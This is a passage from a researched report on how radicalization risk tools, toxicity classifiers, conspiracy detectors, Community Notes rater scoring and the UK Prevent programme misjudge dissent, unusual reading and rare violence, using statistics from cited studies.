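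Exposure to diverse viewpoints did not distinguish the groups as a yes-or-no measure, although its influence over time differed between them. Schuurman and Carthy suggest that radicalization may depend less on predisposing factors, such as a stressful past, than on people reinterpreting their lives through an extremist ideology. If so, a tool that records a person's traits only once would miss much of what drives radicalization.

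In *More alike than unlike?*, Stefanska and Carter (2026) compared 79 violent and 84 non-violent extremist offenders, all men who had served sentences in England and Wales. The violent offenders more often had a history of violence, difficulties with other people, and attitudes that favored violence. Earlier violence and antisocial behavior distinguished violent right-wing offenders from non-violent ones, while violent Islamist offenders were more likely than their non-violent counterparts to endorse violence. "Non-violent" here includes people who incited others or received terrorist training, so we can learn little from the study about peaceful critics. But it suggests that even among convicted extremists, past conduct helps to identify the violent ones.

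The choice of comparison group can even reverse a warning sign. Clemmow and colleagues found that lone-actor terrorists were more likely than the general public to have a diagnosed mental disorder. Stefanska and Carter studied prisoners and found that major mental disorders were more common in the non-violent group. Tools trained separately on these two datasets could end up with opposite weights for a similar feature.

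Opinions also change, so a risk score that still counts what someone wrote at 17 may reflect an opinion they no longer hold. *Understanding Changes in Violent Extremist Attitudes During the Transition to Early Adulthood* (Nivette, Echelmeyer and colleagues, 2021) followed 910 young people in Zürich and found that their support for extremist violence mostly stayed the same or fell between the ages of 17 and 20. Changes in their self-control, how they handled conflict, and how much their friends disapproved of violence partly explained the changes in support.

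### Nonconformity, openness and autism

Wolfowicz and colleagues have no pooled estimate for nonconformity, so the best evidence comes from similar traits, such as openness, which covers curiosity and inventiveness. More open people were, if anything, slightly less inclined toward political violence. Openness had a correlation of −0.10 with radical attitudes (four estimates, with an interval that included zero) and −0.16 with radical intentions (ten estimates).

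Authoritarianism, which the review describes as submission to higher authority combined with aggression toward outsiders, correlated with radical attitudes (0.25) and radical behavior (0.18), though only two estimates support the second figure. People who accepted large differences in power between leaders and subordinates also tended to have stronger radical intentions (0.23). People who defer to authority are therefore not necessarily peaceful. Someone can defy the government while obeying the leaders of a violent movement, and a classifier that checks only for defiance would miss the obedience.

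Social isolation is the form of nonconformity with the most evidence linking it to radicalism. The police app in Xinjiang treats avoiding one's neighbors as suspicious, and the closest factor in the review is disconnectedness, or a lack of social contacts and activity. Disconnectedness had a correlation of 0.16 with radical attitudes across seven samples, but the review gives no estimate for behavior. A related measure, weak attachment to the society one lives in, had correlations of 0.20 with attitudes and 0.11 with behavior. Both differ from having odd habits, since a person who keeps unusual hours may still have close friends and a strong attachment to the country.

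Observers can easily mistake autistic behavior for coldness or secrecy. Clemmow and colleagues cite earlier work that found higher rates of autism among lone-actor terrorists than in the general population. But lone actors are only one type of terrorist, and there are so few of them that almost every autistic person would still be harmless. A higher rate also wouldn't show that autism causes violence, or that traits that merely look autistic are useful warning signs.

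The evidence points to no added risk from openness. Isolation is weakly linked to radical attitudes, but it is unknown whether it is linked to violence. It is also unknown whether autism or nonconformity in general predicts violence, so an operator who gives either one a positive weight is guessing.

### Unusual reading

Monitoring what people read is easier to justify than monitoring eccentricity, but only if the reading is extremist. In *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022) reviewed four experiments and 49 observational studies.

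In the experiments, researchers compared people who had seen material expected to increase radicalization with people who hadn't. The average effect was $g = 0.08$, where $g$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the material would score higher than about 53% of those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.19, so the true effect could be zero. For people with aggressive personalities, the effect was 0.13, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.25. The experiments tested only a single viewing, so they can't rule out a larger effect from months of immersion.

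The observational studies found larger differences. Watching television had almost no correlation with radical attitudes and intentions (0.01). But exposure to radical content online correlated with radical behavior at 0.23 when it was passive, such as seeing a video, and at 0.28 when it was active, meaning that people interacted with the content or with others around it. Those correlations are fairly large for this field. An investigator who already has a reason to look at someone would be wrong to treat a long history of engaging with terrorist propaganda as irrelevant.

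Wolfowicz and colleagues judged most of the studies in their media review to be of low quality. The studies generally couldn't show whether the reading came before the radicalization, and people who already support violence presumably look for material that agrees with them. Differences in age, sex or self-control might also explain part of the link between reading and radicalization.

The fact that some attackers read a particular book is even weaker evidence that its readers are dangerous. Researchers have connected *The Turner Diaries*, a 1978 novel, with several terrorists, including the Oklahoma City bomber. To turn this into a risk score, someone would also need to know how many harmless people have read the novel.

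For several kinds of extremist material, Clemmow and colleagues measured that missing number. They put their most sensitive questions directly to 706 of their respondents:

| Activity | Share of the general public |
|---|---|
| Engaged with material from any political group | 56.1% |
| Engaged with an extremist group's propaganda | 19.6% |
| Engaged with propaganda about lone-actor terrorists | 18.7% |
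| Engaged with propaganda by lone-actor terrorists, such as manifestos | 11.9% |
| Interacted with extremists online | 10.9% |
| Searched online for extremist material | 7.1% |

The respondents were aged 18 to 50 and came from a paid survey panel, so the figures may not represent the whole population. The researchers also tried to get more honest answers indirectly. They gave people a list of statements, asked only how many were true of them, and compared the totals with those of a group whose list lacked the sensitive statement. The method produced impossible negative percentages for 17 of the 25 items, so the researchers relied on the direct answers instead.

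When Clemmow and colleagues compared these answers with their records of lone-actor terrorists, most signs of contact with extremism were more common among the terrorists, except reading attackers' own writings and reading material about them. The terrorists also more often had criminal convictions, low self-control, a recent crisis, escalating anger, access to a stockpile of weapons, or experience of prejudice or injustice. The general public more often had university experience and children, but also chronic stress and financial problems. The terrorists' records may leave out much of their reading, just as they seldom include broken promises. Finding no difference in manifesto reading is therefore a reason to doubt this warning sign, but it doesn't prove the sign is useless.

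The survey also limits how strongly such reading can indicate that someone is an attacker. If every attacker and 19.6% of harmless people had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda, learning that someone had done so would multiply the odds that they are an attacker by 1/0.196, or about 5. In the earlier example of a city with 10 attackers among 1,000,000 people, the odds would rise from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20,000. The increase would be smaller if some attackers had never engaged with propaganda.

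Exposure to conspiracy theories seems even less informative. In the Dutch survey, the most violent group had come across COVID-19 conspiracy theories about as often as the peaceful group had.

Engaging with extremist material is weakly linked to violence, and researchers have detected no link for general media use. It is unknown whether reading that is merely unusual, such as obscure philosophy or the publications of a small peaceful party, is linked to violence. The correlations for radical content can't be applied to it, because they come from studies of a different kind of reading.

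### Why survey correlations don't carry over to rare violence

The size of a correlation depends on how common the outcome is, and serious violence is much rarer in the population than in the samples researchers use. A correlation of 0.28 in those samples therefore doesn't show that a classifier could pick out a useful share of future attackers.

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 20,000 have some trait and 100 do serious harm. The trait is most informative if all 100 people who do serious harm have it. Even then, only 100 of the 20,000 people with the trait do serious harm, or 0.5%, and the correlation between the trait and serious harm is about 0.06. That correlation is very small by the 2021 review's standards, even though nobody without the trait does serious harm.

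To see where the ceiling comes from, let $q$ be the share of people who hold the trait, $p$ the share who do harm, and $a$ the share who do both. The correlation between two yes-or-no facts is

$r = \frac{a - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$

When harm is rarer than the trait, $a$ can be no larger than $p$. Setting $a = p$ and simplifying gives the highest possible correlation:

$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}$

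With $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.001$, the result is 0.063.

Researchers can find higher correlations when they count more common acts or deliberately include many terrorists. Duindam and colleagues, for example, counted fights and vandalism with a political or religious motive, and 4% of their respondents reported violence against people. Other researchers compare known terrorists with ordinary people, so terrorists make up a far larger share of the sample than of the population.

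Suppose researchers compare 100 attackers with 100 other people and find that 46 of the attackers and 20 of the others read extremist material. The correlation between reading it and being an attacker is 0.28. At the same rates, the readers in the population of 100,000 include 46 of the 100 attackers and 19,980 of the 99,900 harmless people. The correlation falls to 0.02, and only about 0.23% of the readers are attackers.

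Although the figure is low, readers in this example are still more than three times as likely as non-readers to be attackers. The habit has some relevance, but it can't justify much action against any one reader.

Rarer traits can correlate more strongly with harm. If only 1% of people held a trait, its highest possible correlation with harm would be 0.31, and up to 10% of the holders could be harmful, so narrow facts about conduct can be more informative than common opinions. In the survey by Clemmow and colleagues, 0.1% of respondents said they had joined an extremist group, while 19.6% said they had engaged with such a group's propaganda. Joining could therefore be a much more informative sign than engaging with propaganda.

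Several weak signs together can be more informative than one, and Clemmow and colleagues recommend looking at combinations of factors. Suppose that a tool flags only people with three independent signs, each as informative as the reading in the example. It would flag about 10 of the 100 attackers and about 800 harmless people. Its precision would be 1.2%, about five times higher than with one sign, but it would miss 90 attackers. In practice it would do worse, because people who distrust the police often distrust the courts too, so the second sign adds little information.

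Combining signs sensibly also requires weighting them, but Wolfowicz and colleagues point out in the 2021 review that most risk tools for radicalization have no evidence-based weights. These tools mostly record whether each factor is present, which can produce many false positives. If a tool only counts factors, distrust of institutions can add as much to a person's score as a conviction for violence.

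## How do content moderation systems mistake dissent for abuse or conspiracy?

A content moderation system judges a post that already exists, so it doesn't have to predict rare violence from weak signs. It can still misjudge a post by reacting to its words and missing why the writer used them. Researchers have documented this error well for posts about minority groups. The evidence on political dissent is thinner, and the best of it concerns critics of pandemic policy whom classifiers mistake for conspiracy theorists.

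### How a word comes to count as abuse

To train a toxicity classifier, a company pays people to read thousands of comments and mark the toxic ones. Their votes become the labels.

Suppose raters mark 1,000 of 10,000 comments as toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 60 of those and in 40 of the rest. The word is then 13.5 times as frequent in toxic comments as in the others. A simple classifier that treats each word as a separate clue would multiply the odds of toxicity by 13.5 whenever it finds the word. For the sentence "I am a gay man", if the other words are neutral, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 1, a score of 60%. This can happen even if the raters made no mistakes, because a word that helps predict toxicity across the whole dataset can still be misleading in a sentence like this one.

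In an early evaluation of Perspective API, a toxicity classifier built by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, Dixon and colleagues (2018) found that it scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that academic classifiers disproportionately flagged African American English. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recounts both findings and reports that Perspective also disproportionately flagged the dialect.

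A political word such as "liar" probably raises the score of a calm, factual comment in the same way, and the raters' opinions may raise it further. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity covers "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion, and a rater who trusts the government is probably quicker to find an accusation against it unreasonable. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that raters' beliefs affect the labels in borderline cases. But Jigsaw didn't document who its raters were, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened with Perspective.

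### Perspective API's influence and closure

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 and offered it for free. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media used it in their comment systems. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for comparison with other classifiers, another 50 to measure online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models, and 29 to filter language models' training text. Its errors therefore affect much more than comment sections. If a developer removes everything Perspective flags from the training data and later grades the model with Perspective, the developer can't tell from the grade what the filter wrongly removed.

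Critics of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier object to several design choices that would disadvantage dissenters. Jigsaw's published definition says a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let raters label a comment toxic for either reason alone. Rude criticism of an official could therefore count as toxic even if it drove nobody away. The tool also scores text without context, so an insult gets the same score whether its target is a head of government or a child. It has also labeled replies that oppose hate speech as hateful.

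Its scores are also easy to misread as the chance that a real comment is toxic. Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. In the invented example above, assuming an even split would raise the score of "I am a gay man" from 60% to 93%.

Gervais and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Hartmann and colleagues, provide the most direct evidence on political speech. They compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of political incivility. Perspective's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. The tool therefore identified political incivility poorly, but a low F1 doesn't show whether it mostly flagged civil tweets or mostly missed uncivil ones.

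Perspective's scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model, and it did not publish version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. A critic's comment that Perspective blocked one year might have passed the next.

Perspective may have been no worse than its competitors. It outperformed academic models at finding hate speech in real-world settings, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that its failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. They have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that it can still be studied.

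### An audit of Twitch's chat filter

Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat. Its AutoMod tool holds back messages it classifies as harmful, and streamers can choose which categories it filters and how strictly. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod from outside, using private streams that only the research team could see. One automated account sent messages, another recorded which ones appeared, and a third collected AutoMod's reasons for blocking the rest. They sent over 107,000 comments from four research datasets, with the filters for hate based on disability, gender, sexuality, race, ethnicity and religion at their strictest setting.

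| Test messages | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts (SBIC) | 19% | 9% |
| Real posts with implicit hate (IHC) | 6% | 3% |
| Machine-written implicit hate (ToxiGen) | 7% | 2% |
| Messages written to fool classifiers (DynaHate) | 41% | 41% |
| All four datasets | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod let through 78% of the hateful messages. Its blocks were also weak evidence of hate, since it was only about 1.4 times as likely to block a hateful message as a harmless one overall, and no more likely on DynaHate. DynaHate is deliberately difficult, so ordinary chat should produce fewer false alarms.

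Shukla and colleagues then ran smaller experiments to find out what AutoMod was reacting to. They took 110 offensive messages that it had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the neutral group names with slurs. AutoMod then blocked all 110. To test whether it used the surrounding conversation, they sent 100 hateful messages on their own and then mixed with 100 harmless ones. It blocked the same 35 hateful messages both times. Small changes to sensitive phrases, such as altered spelling or added spaces, cut its detection rate from 100% to as little as 4%.

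The experiment most relevant to people who say unpopular or unusual things tested how often Twitch's AutoMod blocks harmless sentences. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering way. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had the language model GPT-4o write sentences that used them to educate or empower. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

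Those percentages apply to people who discuss bigotry in order to explain or oppose it, not to harmless chat in general, because the researchers built every sentence around a phrase likely to be flagged. A streamer can manually allow a phrase, but that also lets through messages that use it as abuse.

The problem extends beyond Twitch. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), another audit led by Hartmann, examined commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, that companies can build into their products. As Shukla and colleagues summarize it, most of the services missed implicit hate but too often flagged educational and empowering content, slurs reclaimed by the targeted group, and speech against hate. The services often relied on group names, such as "black", to make decisions.

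Both audits show that filters mistake discussion of abuse for abuse itself, which probably affects campaigners who quote a hateful remark to condemn it. Neither audit compared political opinions, so testing whether the filters treat left-wing and right-wing campaigners differently would require matched pairs.

### Telling criticism from conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are harder to classify, because both critics and conspiracy theorists distrust authority. In *What Distinguishes Conspiracy from Critical Narratives?*, Korenčić, Chulvi and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier classifiers ignored the difference between the two groups' messages, and built a dataset to teach classifiers that difference. They searched 2,273 public Telegram channels for posts that opposed the mainstream view of COVID-19, and kept 5,000 messages in English and 5,000 in Spanish.

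Three linguists labeled every message in each language, and the majority label was final. A message counted as conspiracy if, for example, it blamed the pandemic or the vaccines on a secret plan by a small malevolent group, claimed that the pandemic wasn't real, or accused people who deny the plot of being part of it. It counted as critical if it questioned whether the vaccines worked, linked them to side effects without alleging intent, asked about such effects, or supported refusing vaccination. The main difference is that critics blame institutions and bad decisions, while conspiracy theorists blame a hidden group that means to do harm.

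Under these rules, a message can be angry, mistaken about the science and deeply distrustful of the government, and still count as criticism. This makes the scheme much fairer to dissenters than one that treats any opposition to official policy as a warning sign. But applying the rules takes judgment, and the English-language linguists agreed less about criticism than about conspiracy. They scored 0.60 for criticism and 0.79 for conspiracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

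Korenčić and colleagues then found that conspiracy messages contained more words associated with anger and more words associated with political violence than critical messages did. Conspiracy messages also more often named both sides of a conflict, meaning the people who carry out official policy and the people who campaign against it (17.8% of conspiracy messages, compared with 9.5% of critical ones).

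These are differences between averages, and the two groups overlap a lot. More than four in five conspiracy messages didn't name both sides, and many critics are angry. A classifier that relied on anger would therefore flag angry critics and miss calm conspiracy theorists. Korenčić and colleagues conclude that conspiratorial discourse is more harmful, but they measured only the writers' words, not what they did afterward.

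### The errors that remain

Eighty-two teams entered a contest based on the dataset at PAN 2024, part of a series of text-analysis competitions. The organizers ranked the systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which here measures the correlation between the linguists' yes-or-no labels and the classifier's. According to PAN's *Oppositional thinking analysis*, the best English system scored 0.84 and the best Spanish one 0.74. A standard language model that the organizers supplied for comparison scored 0.80 in English and 0.67 in Spanish.

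The systems' errors can be calculated from the published scores. The English winner labeled 38 of 655 critical messages as conspiracy (5.8%) and 35 of 345 conspiracy messages as criticism (10.1%). The Spanish winner made the same errors on 44 of 634 critical messages (6.9%) and 74 of 366 conspiracy messages (20.2%). Both systems therefore mislabeled conspiracy messages at a higher rate than critical ones. Korenčić and colleagues found the same pattern in their own classifiers and think it occurs because many conspiracy messages only hint at a plot.

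Even a low error rate of 5.8% for critical messages can produce more wrong flags than correct ones when conspiracy theories are rare. They made up about a third of the test messages. Suppose a platform ran the winning English classifier on 10,000 messages that opposed official policy, of which only 500 were conspiracy theories, and the classifier's error rates stayed the same. It would correctly flag about 449 conspiracy messages and wrongly flag about 551 critical ones.

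The error rates might also be higher outside the contest. Every message came from channels that opposed the mainstream view of the pandemic, and the researchers left out messages that were neither critical nor conspiratorial. A platform has to handle such messages too, and topics other than COVID-19.

Mhalgi, Pulipaka and Kübler (2024), in *IUCL at PAN 2024*, describe the winning English system. They expanded its training set from about 4,000 texts to about 20,000 by adding pages from conspiracy websites and mainstream pages on the same topics, and labeled all the mainstream pages as critical. This improved the results, although many of the mainstream pages presumably criticized nobody. The system may therefore have learned partly to recognize the style of conspiracy websites, and might mislabel a critic who writes in that style as a conspiracy theorist.

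In an analysis of which words affected one system's verdicts, "Illuminati" was the strongest sign of conspiracy in one message. Such a word is usually a good clue, but people who mock belief in the Illuminati use it too. In a conspiracy message that the system mistook for criticism, it gave weight only to a period.

Progress since the contest has been slow. In *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis*, Revilla, Fernández-de-Retana and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.840 on the same English test, against 0.838 for the 2024 winner. Their system is much smaller, and it identifies the people, groups and things in a message that led to its verdict. They argue that a classifier that can't show why it flagged a message gives the writer no basis for an appeal. Because the labels are so contestable, an explanation may help a critic more than a slightly higher score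 would.

### Can a false label create conspiracy theorists?

Korenčić, Chulvi and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Oppositional Thinking Analysis PAN Task at CLEF 2024*, argue that moderators could push critics toward conspiracy groups by wrongly labeling them conspiracy theorists. They draw on social identity theory, which holds that people get part of their identity from the groups they belong to. Someone wrongly called a conspiracy theorist loses standing with other people, and may join a conspiracy group because it offers support and a way to feel respected again.

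They combine this with two claims from other research. One is that people adopt a full conspiracy worldview gradually, starting by questioning official positions, so many critics may be at an early stage of that path. The other is that how much someone interacts with conspiracy theorists best predicts whether they join a conspiracy community, as Phadke and colleagues (2021) found.

The argument is plausible, but Korenčić and colleagues did not test it in either paper. The result about interaction doesn't prove it, because people who are already drawn to conspiracy theories probably seek out others who believe them. A proper test would take critics whose posts a platform wrongly labeled and similar critics whose posts it left alone, and compare how many in each group later joined conspiracy communities. A platform could run this test by randomly withholding labels from some borderline posts.

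If the effect is real, a platform that lowers its threshold to catch more conspiracy theories might end up with more conspiracy theorists. Even without the effect, a false label would be unfair to the critic.

### Scoring raters by how much they agree

Some platforms ask their users to judge content, which raises the question of whose judgments to trust. On X, formerly Twitter, members of the Community Notes program write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other members rate the notes as helpful or not. The system models the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

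$r_{un} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u g_n$

where $\mu$ is the general average, $h_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $f_u g_n$ is how well the note fits the rater's outlook. What remains, $i_n$, is how helpful people find the note regardless of outlook, and X shows the note publicly if $i_n$ is at least 0.4. A note that only one political camp likes gets a high $f_u g_n$ from that camp but a low $i_n$, so it stays hidden.

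In September 2022 the program began scoring raters as well. A rater's score goes up when a rating matches the note's final status and down when it doesn't, and members need a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers can also lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their last five were judged unhelpful. Because the rater score treats disagreement with the final status as a sign of unreliability, a careful rater with a minority view can lose influence.

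In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 1,202 members who were active before and after the change. The correlation between how well a note fitted a member's outlook and the rating the member gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Across the program, the share of raters with a minority outlook fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the center on average.

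This could mean that raters became more fair-minded. Alimohammadi and colleagues think it more likely that they began to guess the outcome. In their model, a rater reports a mixture of an honest opinion $r^*$ and the expected consensus $m$:

$a = \rho\, r^* + (1 - \rho)\, m$

Here $\rho$ is the weight on honesty, which they assume is lower for controversial notes. A rater who privately values a note at 0.2, expects a consensus of 0.8, and weights the two equally will report 0.5. If many raters do this, the system can't recover how helpful they really find the note.

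The share of newly annotated posts that concerned controversial topics fell by 3.4 percentage points from the 12 weeks before 1 October 2022 to the 12 weeks after. Raters with a minority outlook also moved away from controversial notes, by 7.5 points relative to other raters. Over a somewhat longer period, the share of posts whose first note was eventually rated helpful rose less for controversial topics (from 6.1% to 12.6%) than for other topics (from 6.2% to 19.9%).

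Controversial posts therefore fell behind other posts in their chance of getting a helpful note, even though that chance was higher than before. Alimohammadi and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive and note that X relaxed its standard for "helpful" at about the same time. Elon Musk also bought the company that October, and the US held midterm elections in November, either of which could have changed who took part and what they discussed. The evidence is consistent with the rule discouraging dissent, but the rule's effect can't be separated from the effects of everything else that changed that autumn.

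The paper also proposes scoring raters by how predictable their ratings are, given their usual outlook. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority would keep full influence, while someone who rates at random would lose it. On later Community Notes data, this method's median prediction error was 28% lower than the existing approach's, and its average error was 5.7% lower. X could apparently stop penalizing disagreement without making its predictions worse.

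### Language models as moderators

Language models can read a whole message in light of a written policy, so they should depend less on single words. Some evidence supports this. When Shukla and colleagues gave several language models Twitch's guidelines and no examples, the models detected hate better than AutoMod. In the PAN contest, one team used DeepSeek V2 with written instructions and no task-specific training, and scored 0.78 on the English test, close to the 0.80 of the organizers' trained model. Models have improved greatly since then.

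The result still depends on how the operator words the policy. Hartmann and colleagues observe that, with models such as Llama Guard, whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harmful.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it was introducing more advanced AI systems to moderate its apps. By June, AI was doing half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). The Financial Times reported that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for certain types of content by the end of the year (The News International, 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*). The 90% figure refers to the amount of work, not the number of employees.

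In November 2026 several unnamed Meta employees told the Guardian that the change was going badly. They said the AI handled nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes one who said that even people who know someone at Meta have trouble reaching anybody who can help with a complicated case. *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that layoffs had reduced some review teams by half or two-thirds, and that one employee worried faster systems could make mistakes at a greater scale.

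*AI social media content moderation. What could possibly go wrong?* (WorldbyStorm, 2026) quotes the Guardian, which connected these concerns with account suspensions at important political moments. The Guardian's examples include the suspension of the US protest account No Kings before the midterm elections and restrictions on accounts that supported President Lula during Brazil's election. Meta said most of the Brazilian removals followed valid court orders or electoral rules. Those removals would not be classifier errors, and the Guardian's examples don't establish that AI made the other decisions.

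Meta rejects the criticism. It says that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more real violations. It also says that users can appeal, and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation are baseless.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes on a batch of posts, five of them on political criticism. AI could make 87 mistakes on the same batch, 13% fewer overall, but make 15 of them on political criticism, three times as many as the human reviewers. If it also reviewed twice as many posts of the same kind, it would make 174 mistakes, 30 of them on political criticism, and fewer employees would be left to hear the appeals.

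## How do tools that look for extremists treat belief and reading?

Counter-terrorism officials want to find people before they attack, when there may be little evidence except what those people believe, say and read. Some use checklists that a trained assessor fills in, and others use software that searches posts, payments or web traffic. Both methods use belief as evidence, sometimes with good reason.

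### What the checklists ask

Three of the best-known checklists are ERG22+, VERA-2R and TRAP-18. British officials developed ERG22+ for people convicted of extremist offenses. VERA-2R assesses violent extremists, often in prison or on probation, while TRAP-18 is mainly for people who might attack alone. Each mixes questions about a person's outlook with questions about preparation for violence.

| Checklist | Some items on belief, grievance or identity | Some items on intent or preparation |
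|---|---|---|
| ERG22+ | Sense of injustice; need for identity and belonging; political or moral motivation | Attitudes that justify offending; relevant skills; access to networks, money or equipment |
| VERA-2R | Perceived injustice; hostility to national identity; rejection of democratic society | A chosen target; planning; paramilitary or explosives training |
| TRAP-18 | Personal grievance and moral outrage; an ideology that frames them; dependence on an online community | Research or preparation for an attack; telling someone else about it; a direct threat |

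ERG22+ has 22 factors, and assessors can add others. Thirteen concern engagement (what draws a person to a cause), six concern intent to do harm, and three concern the capability to do it. A student who has just left home might join a peaceful campaign against police violence, make friends there and want to change the law. That student could meet four of the engagement factors (a grievance, a need to belong, a political motive and a time of transition) without being willing to hurt anyone.

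TRAP-18 separates conduct from background more clearly. It has eight warning behaviors, such as preparing an attack, and ten longer-term characteristics, such as a thwarted career. A single warning behavior is enough to warrant active management of the case, while longer-term characteristics alone warrant only monitoring. But two of the eight warning behaviors, fixation on a cause and identification with earlier attackers, are partly about what someone thinks.

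One of the ten longer-term characteristics, "creativity and innovation", refers to a planned attack that uses a new method. An assessor who knows this definition wouldn't count a suspect's paintings as a sign of it, but a language model given only the item's name might.

Assessors use structured professional judgment instead of simply adding up the items. CREST, a British research center on security threats, describes this as a framework that supports an assessor's own judgment without replacing it. This helps the student, because a sensible assessor can see that four engagement factors mean very little when there is no sign of intent. But nobody can inspect how much weight each item gets, because the weights exist only in the assessor's head, and another assessor may weigh the items differently.

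Nobody has fully tested how well such tools predict violence. CREST notes that terrorism offenses are so rare that the tools are hard to test, and that studies seldom include the general population. In a review for the Council of Europe, *Report on factors driving violent extremism leading to terrorism*, Gill, Marchment and Clemmow (2026) conclude that no factor is predictive alone, though combinations raise the likelihood. That is a reason to ask about many factors, but it doesn't establish that the items on belief improve a prediction once the assessor knows about intent and preparation.

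The *Independent Review of Prevent* (Shawcross, 2023) explains that British officials later used the ERG22+ factors outside prisons, in a framework for Channel, a program of early support for people who might be drawn into terrorism. Channel's version of the political item is a desire for political or moral change, which every campaigner has. Shawcross acknowledged that the framework was based on a small sample of cases and that its evidence base was classified. He was still encouraged by the assessments he saw, and recommended keeping the framework under a more neutral name.

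Moving the items from prisons to Channel changed what assessors use them for. Prisons use ERG22+ to assess people who have already committed an extremist offense, so a grievance can help explain the offense. Teenagers whom schools refer to Channel usually haven't committed one, so assessors have to use the same grievance to predict an offense, even though grievances are common among teenagers.

### What happens after a Prevent referral

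Channel is part of Prevent, the British program that aims to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Schools, universities, health services, councils and prisons have had a legal duty to take part since 2015. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) sets out the steps. A teacher who notices something worrying checks it with the school's safeguarding lead and, if the concern remains, sends the police a referral form. Specialist officers then assess the case using the Prevent Assessment Framework. They can close it, suggest another service, or pass it to a Channel panel of local officials, police, teachers and health workers.

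The panel may adopt the case and offer mentoring, theological guidance or careers help. Participation is voluntary, and a parent or guardian must consent for anyone under 18.

Referrals to Prevent reached a record 10,293 in the year to September 2025, up 39% on the previous 12 months, as Henrys reports in *Hundreds of children under 10 referred to Prevent*. They concerned 9,957 people, some of whom were referred more than once. Children aged 11 to 15 made up 36% of the referrals where age was known. Panels discussed 2,159 cases and adopted 1,810, according to ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*, and 56% of the people in adopted cases accepted support.

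Rights & Security International's *More autistic people referred to Prevent, new Home Office statistics indicate* points out that about 79% of the referrals led to no further action or to a service outside Prevent. Not all of these were false positives. The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) gives a fuller breakdown for the year to March 2025, when 6,999 of 8,778 referrals ended before a panel discussion. Police directed 4,363 of those people to other services, such as schools and health care. The other 2,636 required no further action from Prevent, but they include people already receiving its support and people too dangerous for it.

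Directing someone to another service doesn't guarantee that they get help. The Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026) found that at least 65% of school and college referrals of children ended with the child returned to an education setting. In 93% of those cases, the child received no support from Prevent. Many of the children had worried their teachers for reasons unrelated to belief, such as sharing videos of beheadings or idolizing famous attackers, and 71% of all child referrals involved no clear ideology.

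The government deliberately accepts that many referrals will be closed. The Home Office's *Key principles of Prevent* (2026) argues that it is far better to receive referrals that turn out not to matter than to miss someone who needs support. Shawcross made the related argument that about 11% of Prevent referrals led to Channel support at the time, close to the 10% of referrals about children in need that led to a child protection plan. Patel reports in *Statutory Prevent duty led to 'over-reporting' of referrals in colleges, review finds* that an independent commission was more critical, blaming over-reporting on inconsistent training that encouraged staff to refer students "when in doubt".

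The harm from an unnecessary referral depends on its lasting effects. The Home Office says that a referral doesn't lead to a criminal record. Jacob Smith of Rights & Security International says that referrals leave people with long-lasting police records. They can both be right, because the police keep records about people who have no convictions. A pupil who learns of such a record may also become more careful about asking questions in class, and a count of closed cases would not include that effect.

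Nobody can calculate Prevent's precision from these figures, because a panel's decision to adopt a case doesn't prove that the person would have become a terrorist. Panels adopt some cases only to assess them further. Officials can also close the case of someone dangerous, as they did with the teenager who later killed three girls in Southport. In *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026), the National Audit Office found evidence that Prevent helps the people it supports, but considered it inherently difficult to prove that the program reduces terrorism. It also warned that panels are discussing more borderline cases, which raises the risk that local authorities will decide similar cases differently.

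### Autism, ethnicity and ideology

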